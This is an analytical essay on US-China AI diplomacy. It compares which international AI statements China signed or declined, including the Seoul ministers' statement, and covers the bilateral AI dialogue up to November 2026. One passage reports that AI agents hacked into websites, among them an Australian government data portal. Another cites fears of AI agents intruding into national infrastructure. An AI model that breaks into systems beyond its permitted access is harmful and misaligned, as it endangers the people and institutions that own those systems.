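In the Seoul blueprint, the governments wanted to "maintain human control and involvement" in the use of nuclear weapons. Because China did not endorse it, headlines suggested that Beijing had refused to keep AI away from the nuclear button. Fortune's headline used nearly those words.

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls this a milestone and reports that many observers took it as a sign that the two countries' AI talks could extend to strategic matters.

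The clause in the blueprint is broader than the sentence from Lima. Using a nuclear weapon involves several steps:

1. sensors detect a possible attack;
2. analysts, or software, judge whether the warning is real;
3. advisers present the options to the leader;
4. the leader decides;
5. the armed forces transmit and carry out the order.

Xi and Biden spoke only about the fourth step. The blueprint covers "all actions" critical to informing the decision or carrying it out, so the governments that endorsed it also wanted people involved in the other steps, though they did not ban AI from helping with any of them. A country that used AI to assess warnings could easily accept the Lima sentence, but other governments might cite the blueprint to ask how much its officers relied on AI.

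This difference may have mattered to China, which is secretive about its nuclear forces. In a joint paper in 2022, the United States, Britain and France had also used nearly the same wording as the blueprint, so China would have been endorsing language that three other nuclear powers had already agreed among themselves. No Chinese official is known to have objected to the clause on these grounds.

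A better explanation may be that China objected to other parts of the blueprint, such as the passages on the use of force or risk assessment, and did not object to the nuclear clause. In Lima it could agree to a single idea without accepting a general programme for military AI.

China's position also differed between the two negotiations. In Seoul it was one of 96 participants, and the hosts led the drafting. In Lima the sentence required Xi's agreement, and the other party was the country whose nuclear forces worry China most. Xi got Biden's assurance in return for his own. The United States had already made a similar promise in public, so the exchange placed little new restraint on it, but China gained recognition as an equal.

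Beijing might also have changed its mind between September and November. Without a record of the negotiations, it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the wording, the other contents of the blueprint or China's role in them. But the Lima sentence shows that China was willing by November to say people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the Seoul refusal did not reflect a lasting objection to saying so.

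The sentence is weaker evidence on catastrophic-risk language. It implies that letting a machine decide would be dangerous, but the leaders didn't describe what might happen. The clause on human control in China's own Initiative also implies a danger without describing it.

### A dialogue with two names

The nuclear sentence did not lead to regular talks. The two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Fudan University reports that the second round never made it onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

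The two governments took up the idea again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University saw this as a way to focus on a threat that both governments could acknowledge, without discussing their military competition.

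Bessent also wanted to put American "best practices" and "values" on AI models and then take them to the rest of the world. If that was his aim for the dialogue, China would again be considering rules written by someone else. But with only two parties, it would be harder to present China with a finished text it had not agreed to.

The exchange took place in September, during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Both men were already responsible for the trade negotiations, whereas the Chinese delegates at Bletchley and New Delhi came from the science ministry.

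Xi then visited Washington for a summit that ended on 25 September. Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
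| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incidents | A "communication channel" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | November | November |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI" | Uses "AI" throughout |

The accounts are almost the same apart from the name. Neither describes a particular danger, defines an incident, or commits a government to test anything.

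Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Trump used the term for AI in general, telling reporters that "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The American name is therefore not a warning about machines escaping control, and China's preference for its own name does not show that it rejected such a warning.

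Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and did not adopt the term itself. It replied that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry added that the technology was still developing and that countries could discuss the matter and look for consensus.

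The disagreement could have held up a summit declaration, which needs a single text that everyone accepts. Here each government printed the name it preferred and kept the rest of the text. This flexibility is an advantage of bilateral talks, and may help explain why China sometimes agrees to things with Washington that it does not endorse at larger meetings. But outsiders cannot be sure whether the two governments have agreed to the same thing.

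On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel, with the dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Trump was less enthusiastic about sharing, telling reporters in September that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". The two governments could still warn each other about accidents, but his position makes them less likely to exchange information about their best models.

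### Plans for the November talks

The most detailed account of what China wanted next is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It reported that someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had described September's schedule as very tight, so China and the United States planned to move on to specific problems in November. It then set out three possible subjects. The third was a broader discussion in which other countries would have a voice, and the other two relate directly to what China had not signed in Seoul in May 2024.

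| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Yuyuan Tantian, before the November talks | Bessent, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Agree what counts as a major risk and as serious loss of control | Not among the plans reported |
| Testing | Promote external evaluations and share test data | Not among the three subjects | Exchange practices for testing models before release |
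| Incidents | No reporting system | Settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what to share | A direct channel for reporting serious incidents |

Yuyuan Tantian also called for consequences for a government that failed to report, which goes further than the Seoul ministers did. It named cases in which a model goes out of control or escapes, so it was asking for a practical response to something very close to what the field calls loss of control.

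A media account cannot commit the Chinese government, even if it has access to the government's negotiators, and some of these proposals may have been the account's own. Still, the article is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing finds any discussion of risk levels or information sharing unacceptable. China may be more willing to consider such commitments when it helps to write them and its main rival has to accept them too. Whether it agrees to a reporting rule that Washington can check will test this.

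The plans Bessent presented on 10 November were similar in places. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that he wanted to discuss testing, human control and incidents, but did not say whether the channel agreed in September was already working.

The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The Straits Times also cited the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worried about AI agents breaking into Chinese or American infrastructure. He argued that without a channel, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. His example was plausible, because OpenAI had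 acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed "small circles" in AI, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. She said only that the two sides were in contact about the leaders' meeting, and did not threaten to call it off.

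Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". As at Bletchley, China talked to the United States about the dangers of AI despite new American restrictions on technology.

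Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would resemble the Seoul blueprint's call for human involvement in the use of force and extend the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

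But the evidence for this understanding is weaker than for Lima. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times reported that Xi called for human control of AI in general. Bessent's word "major" also leaves open which operations would count. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person could then have very little control over decisions despite being involved in all of them.

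Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The next formal round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and preparations again went through the trade negotiators.

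## Which explanations fit all the cases

China endorsed six of the ten entries in the table below. Several explanations sound convincing for why it did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but a general one also has to account for the texts it signed.

The table covers texts that other governments wrote or helped to write. It leaves out the UN resolution that China drafted and a 2026 military declaration that neither China nor the United States endorsed. The Seoul ministers' statement is counted as containing catastrophic-risk language because it describes models that could help make chemical weapons or evade human oversight, although it never uses the word "catastrophic". A dash marks a point that does not affect the comparison.

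| Text | China's part | Catastrophic-risk language | Operational commitments | Human rights wording | US joined | Host or author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Attended, endorsed | – | Modest | – | Yes | Netherlands |
| Political Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | Did not join | – | Ten measures | – | Yes | United States |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Invited, attended, signed | Yes, general | Few and loose | Yes | Yes | UK |
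| Leaders' texts, Bletchley and Seoul | Not invited in Seoul, probably not asked at Bletchley; not a party | No | Yes, loose | Yes, in the Seoul Declaration | Yes | UK, then South Korea and UK |
| First UN resolution on AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | No | Encouragement only | Yes, firm | Yes | UN; American draft |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Invited, attended, did not sign | Yes, specific | Yes, loose | Yes | Yes | South Korea and UK |
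| Blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Attended, did not endorse | In part | More than in 2023 | – | Yes | South Korea and four others |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Negotiated, agreed | Implied | No | No | Yes | Biden and Xi |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Invited, attended, signed | No | Hardly any | Yes | No | France, with India |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Invited, attended, endorsed | No | No | No | Yes | India |

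### Warnings of catastrophe

An objection to catastrophic-risk language as such would explain why Beijing signed in Paris and New Delhi but not in Seoul. It doesn't explain why China signed at Bletchley, where the declaration included the word "catastrophic". Few people openly defend this explanation, though someone who knew only about Seoul could easily arrive at it.

A narrower version of this explanation works better. China may accept a broad warning but not a description of models that deceive their supervisors or copy themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* offers some support, reporting that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most subjects) but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official who agreed might tolerate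 the vague Bletchley clause on control but find the Seoul paragraph overdone.

Other Chinese bodies, however, have been willing to be specific. In January 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a draft list of possible standards, including some on loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks where AI meets biology. These documents make it harder to argue that the subject is taboo. But Chinese institutions wrote them, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would sign a foreign government's description of these risks.

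### Operational commitments

The view that China avoids commitments fits the summits best. It explains why China endorsed three of the declarations but not the Seoul ministers' statement. It also fits the military texts, since China endorsed what DW called a "modest" call to action in 2023 but not the more detailed blueprint the next year. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) says China stayed out of the blueprint "likely for strategic reasons". Analysts of the American declaration on military AI likewise suspected that Beijing wanted to keep its options open.

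The UN resolution of March 2024 doesn't fit the explanation that Beijing objects to every form of testing and information sharing. China co-sponsored the resolution two months before the ministers met in Seoul. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists the parts that bear on frontier AI, including testing and evaluation, reports of misuse by third parties, and more sharing of information about risks. China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, also spoke in 2025 of the need for risk testing and assessments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

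The UN resolution only encouraged such measures, whereas the Seoul ministers wrote "we plan to". This difference supports the explanation only weakly, because the ministers heavily qualified their plans. China also had a say in the UN negotiations. But if that is why it treated the two texts differently, its objection was at least partly to who designed the commitments, which is a different explanation.

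The record of Chinese companies doesn't help much here. Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the corporate pledge at Seoul had fulfilled it, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. If promises are this easy to ignore, Beijing had less reason to fear a softer statement. But foreign governments might be more likely to quote a state's promise back at it than a start-up's.

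### Human rights

The table all but rules out human rights wording as the obstacle. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, and both texts refer to human rights. The Paris statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) calls for AI that is "human rights based", which is stronger than the Bletchley wording, and the UN resolution was firmer still. China also endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention human rights and is reproduced in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

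The Seoul ministers were not unusually demanding on human rights. They referred to human rights law "in accordance with each state’s obligations", which did not commit any state to new ones. They also hoped to foster "shared values and mutual trust". Suspicious officials in Beijing might have wondered whose values the ministers meant, but the phrase appears in a sentence about inclusive development.

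None of the analysts quoted on Seoul blames human rights wording for China's missing signature. Sihao Huang's remark about Chinese surveillance even suggests that such wording would not keep China from signing, since he was describing a government that signs it and carries on as before.

China might refuse to sign a declaration that includes a passage on democratic values. The Seoul leaders' declaration included one, but the hosts had not invited China to that session, so there is no way to know whether it would have signed.

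### Partial exclusion

Chinese officials and commentators, from Qin An after Bletchley to the foreign ministry in November 2026, have complained about "small circles". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) noted that the British had aimed part of their summit at "like-minded countries", which the foundation took to mean democracies. If resentment of this treatment decided whether China endorsed a summit's texts, China would refuse those from any summit with a session that excluded it.

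China signed the Bletchley declaration on the first day of the summit. On the second day, the British left its delegate out of the handshakes and the group photograph, The Japan Times reported. Beijing may have known in advance about the smaller second-day session, but the public slight came after China had signed.

In Seoul the leaders met first, and the ministers then built on the leaders' priorities. The explanation fits every summit if it is narrowed to the claim that China objects to endorsing work that an inner group has already begun. But no other summit ran its sessions in that order, so there is no other case to test this version against.

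### South Korea, Britain and Washington

Diplomatic explanations, such as Richard Ghiasy's for Bletchley, are popular with journalists and analysts because there is nearly always a diplomatic meeting or dispute around the same time.

The nearest event to the Seoul summit was the Geneva dialogue between China and the United States eight days earlier. *Striking a Balance* (The Diplomat, 2024) reports that early accounts suggested the Chinese complained about American limits on chips and the Americans raised possible Chinese misuse of AI.

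But China signed at Bletchley, when the American limits on chips were an even more recent grievance. Relations with Washington also do not easily explain the sequence in 2024. China co-sponsored the American resolution in March, stayed out of the ministers' statement in May, and had American support for its own resolution on 1 July. Relations would have had to sour and recover within about three months. China does not simply follow or oppose Washington either, since it signed with the United States at Bletchley and in New Delhi and without it in Paris.

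British diplomacy is also an unlikely explanation. Singer thought in 2024 that it had made Bletchley possible, because Britain could mediate between the United States and China. But Britain also co-hosted the Seoul summit, so having a British host was not enough to secure China's signature. Britain and China started a formal dialogue on AI in 2025.

Relations with South Korea are harder to rule out, because this explanation seems to fit the table as well as operational commitments do. The ministers' statement and the military blueprint are the two texts in the table that China declined to endorse after attending the meeting, and both meetings took place in Seoul. This is probably a coincidence, since China also declined to endorse the military declaration in Spain in 2026.

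### The United Nations

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada used this preference to explain why China refused the military blueprint. Concordia AI reports that a World Internet Conference expert committee led by Chinese members also proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI.

If this explanation were right, China would support UN texts and avoid the rest. Its support for the American resolution fits. But China also endorsed the call to action on military AI and three AI summit declarations, none of which came from a UN body. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention the UN.

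Beijing also pursues its own initiatives outside the UN. In July 2024 it held a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 countries on AI safety "bottom lines" at its annual conference in Shanghai. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's own forum was making progress while China pursued ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure. The two efforts could complement each other, but a government that objected in principle to anything outside the UN would not try to build a second structure.

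China's preference for the UN may matter more when the decision to sign is close. Bletchley's four references to existing international forums gave Chinese officials something to cite at home, while the Seoul ministers offered only "multilateral discussion". That difference could have made a doubtful text harder to defend, though as New Delhi showed, it could not have made a harmless one unacceptable.

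### Rising or falling concern

Evidence from the months around the Seoul summit suggests that China's leaders had not become less worried about frontier AI since Bletchley, so a loss of concern probably does not explain China's missing signature in Seoul. In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then set out three goals for AI during the annual session of China's legislature, and one of them was safety, including human control and risk assessment. In July, two months after Seoul, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety.

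Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted that the Party's document put that call in a section on public safety, after food and drug safety and the prevention of biological dangers, while the leaders dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The official commentaries were mixed: one mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

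Growing concern about AI safety doesn't explain the pattern either. If China's government had been getting more worried, it should have been more willing to sign a safety statement in May 2024 than in November 2023.

Sheehan's account is consistent with this, because he argues that concern rose alongside fear of falling further behind the United States. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview with Colville (2024), Sheehan added that the leadership had stopped treating AI mainly as a matter of public opinion and now saw it as one of national power and geopolitical position. Such a leadership could fear losing control of AI and still refuse to let rivals help set the tests. But it could equally well have signed. Sheehan's account describes motives for and against signing,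 but it can't be used to predict which would be stronger in a given case.

The summits may also have influenced Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in its study of China's safety association, argues that meetings such as Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China. If so, some of the concern that analysts later found resulted from China's participation and can't explain why China took part.

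Concordia AI took the most hopeful view before Seoul. On 14 May 2024 it wrote that China's signature at Bletchley, a joint statement with France and the planned talks with the United States indicated "a growing convergence of views" among major powers. It was comparing the situation with early 2023, and that comparison holds even though China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul eight days later. But the outcome there suggests that governments can agree more about the danger without agreeing on what to do. Concordia AI's report also included less favourable evidence that Chinese industry associations working on AI safety and security were mainly concerned with content and data.

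MIRI makes a stronger claim in its July 2026 collection, that China has "consistently signaled" its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Some of its evidence is strong, such as Xi's own call that month for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which is much closer to practical measures than his 2023 Initiative. But MIRI leaves out the Seoul ministers' statement, the most obvious case against consistency at the summits. It also quotes passages from the Bletchley Declaration on human-centred design and international cooperation, but omits the sentence on catastrophic harm, which would have served its argument best. The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to take part in governing AI, though it was not designed to explain what they sign.

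Sceptics such as Liz Truss and Bill Drexel doubted that China's participation meant much, and most of these texts did require little of the countries that signed them. Sheehan also accepts that China could have signed at Bletchley to keep its seat at the table, whether or not its leaders shared the concern. This view easily explains Paris and New Delhi. Seoul is harder to explain, because signing another non-binding text would have been an easy way to gain goodwill, yet China didn't sign, and foreign journalists could see that its name was missing. The sceptics therefore need to explain why China was less willing to sign that text, and the most likely reason is the text's plans for testing, thresholds and shared data. Their view is then close to the explanation based on operational commitments.

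### What Chinese scholars have said

No Chinese scholar seems to have published an explanation of why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. This may only be because the ministers' statement received little attention in China. Scholars who advise the government also have little to gain from guessing in public about its reasons.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, took part in a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. MIRI quotes him as saying there that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". This sounds like an argument for a single global framework, and it matches his government's position. But he was not talking about Seoul, and his criticism would apply equally to Bletchley.

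Chinese experts seem more comfortable discussing talks with Washington. After the two governments agreed to start a dialogue in May 2026, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) found the Chinese policy community open to discussing the risks of advanced AI. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety. Neither he nor the experts connected this to the summit declarations.

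### Too few cases

The comparison is good at eliminating simple explanations and bad at choosing between the survivors. At least six things changed between the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement:

- The ministers described the dangers in more detail.
- They planned joint work on testing, thresholds and data.
- They met after the leaders, and built on the leaders' priorities.
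- South Korea was a host.
- Safety institutes, which China did not have, were to do much of the work.
- The reassuring references to national circumstances and existing forums were gone.

China signed the earlier text and not the later one, so any of these changes, or a combination of them, could be the reason. The Paris and New Delhi texts don't help separate the two most plausible explanations, because governments removed both the warnings and nearly all the commitments from them. Telling the two apart would require a summit text that either describes models deceiving their supervisors or plans joint testing, but not both, and no summit has produced one.

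The military texts provide more cases, but a state may refuse to discuss how its armed forces use AI for reasons unrelated to civilian models. The blueprint is therefore a useful parallel, but much less useful for testing explanations of China's position at the Seoul AI summit.

The cases also influence one another. Hosts want many signatories and can see what governments accepted at earlier summits, so China's signature on a mild declaration may partly reflect a host's decision to ask for little. Where hosts expected disagreement, as with the leaders' texts, they could leave China off the guest list, and it would remain unknown whether China would have signed.

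An administrative accident is also possible, and comparing the texts cannot rule it out. The Chinese team in Geneva included officials from five government bodies and the Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). If all six had to approve the Seoul statement, one of them could have held it up. But they had sent a joint delegation to Geneva the week before, so they were evidently able to coordinate on AI when they wanted to.

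The most serious gap is that nobody has confirmed that the hosts of the Seoul summit offered China the ministers' statement. If they did not, China is not known to have refused any AI summit declaration, and the difference that all these explanations are meant to account for would result from the hosts' decision.
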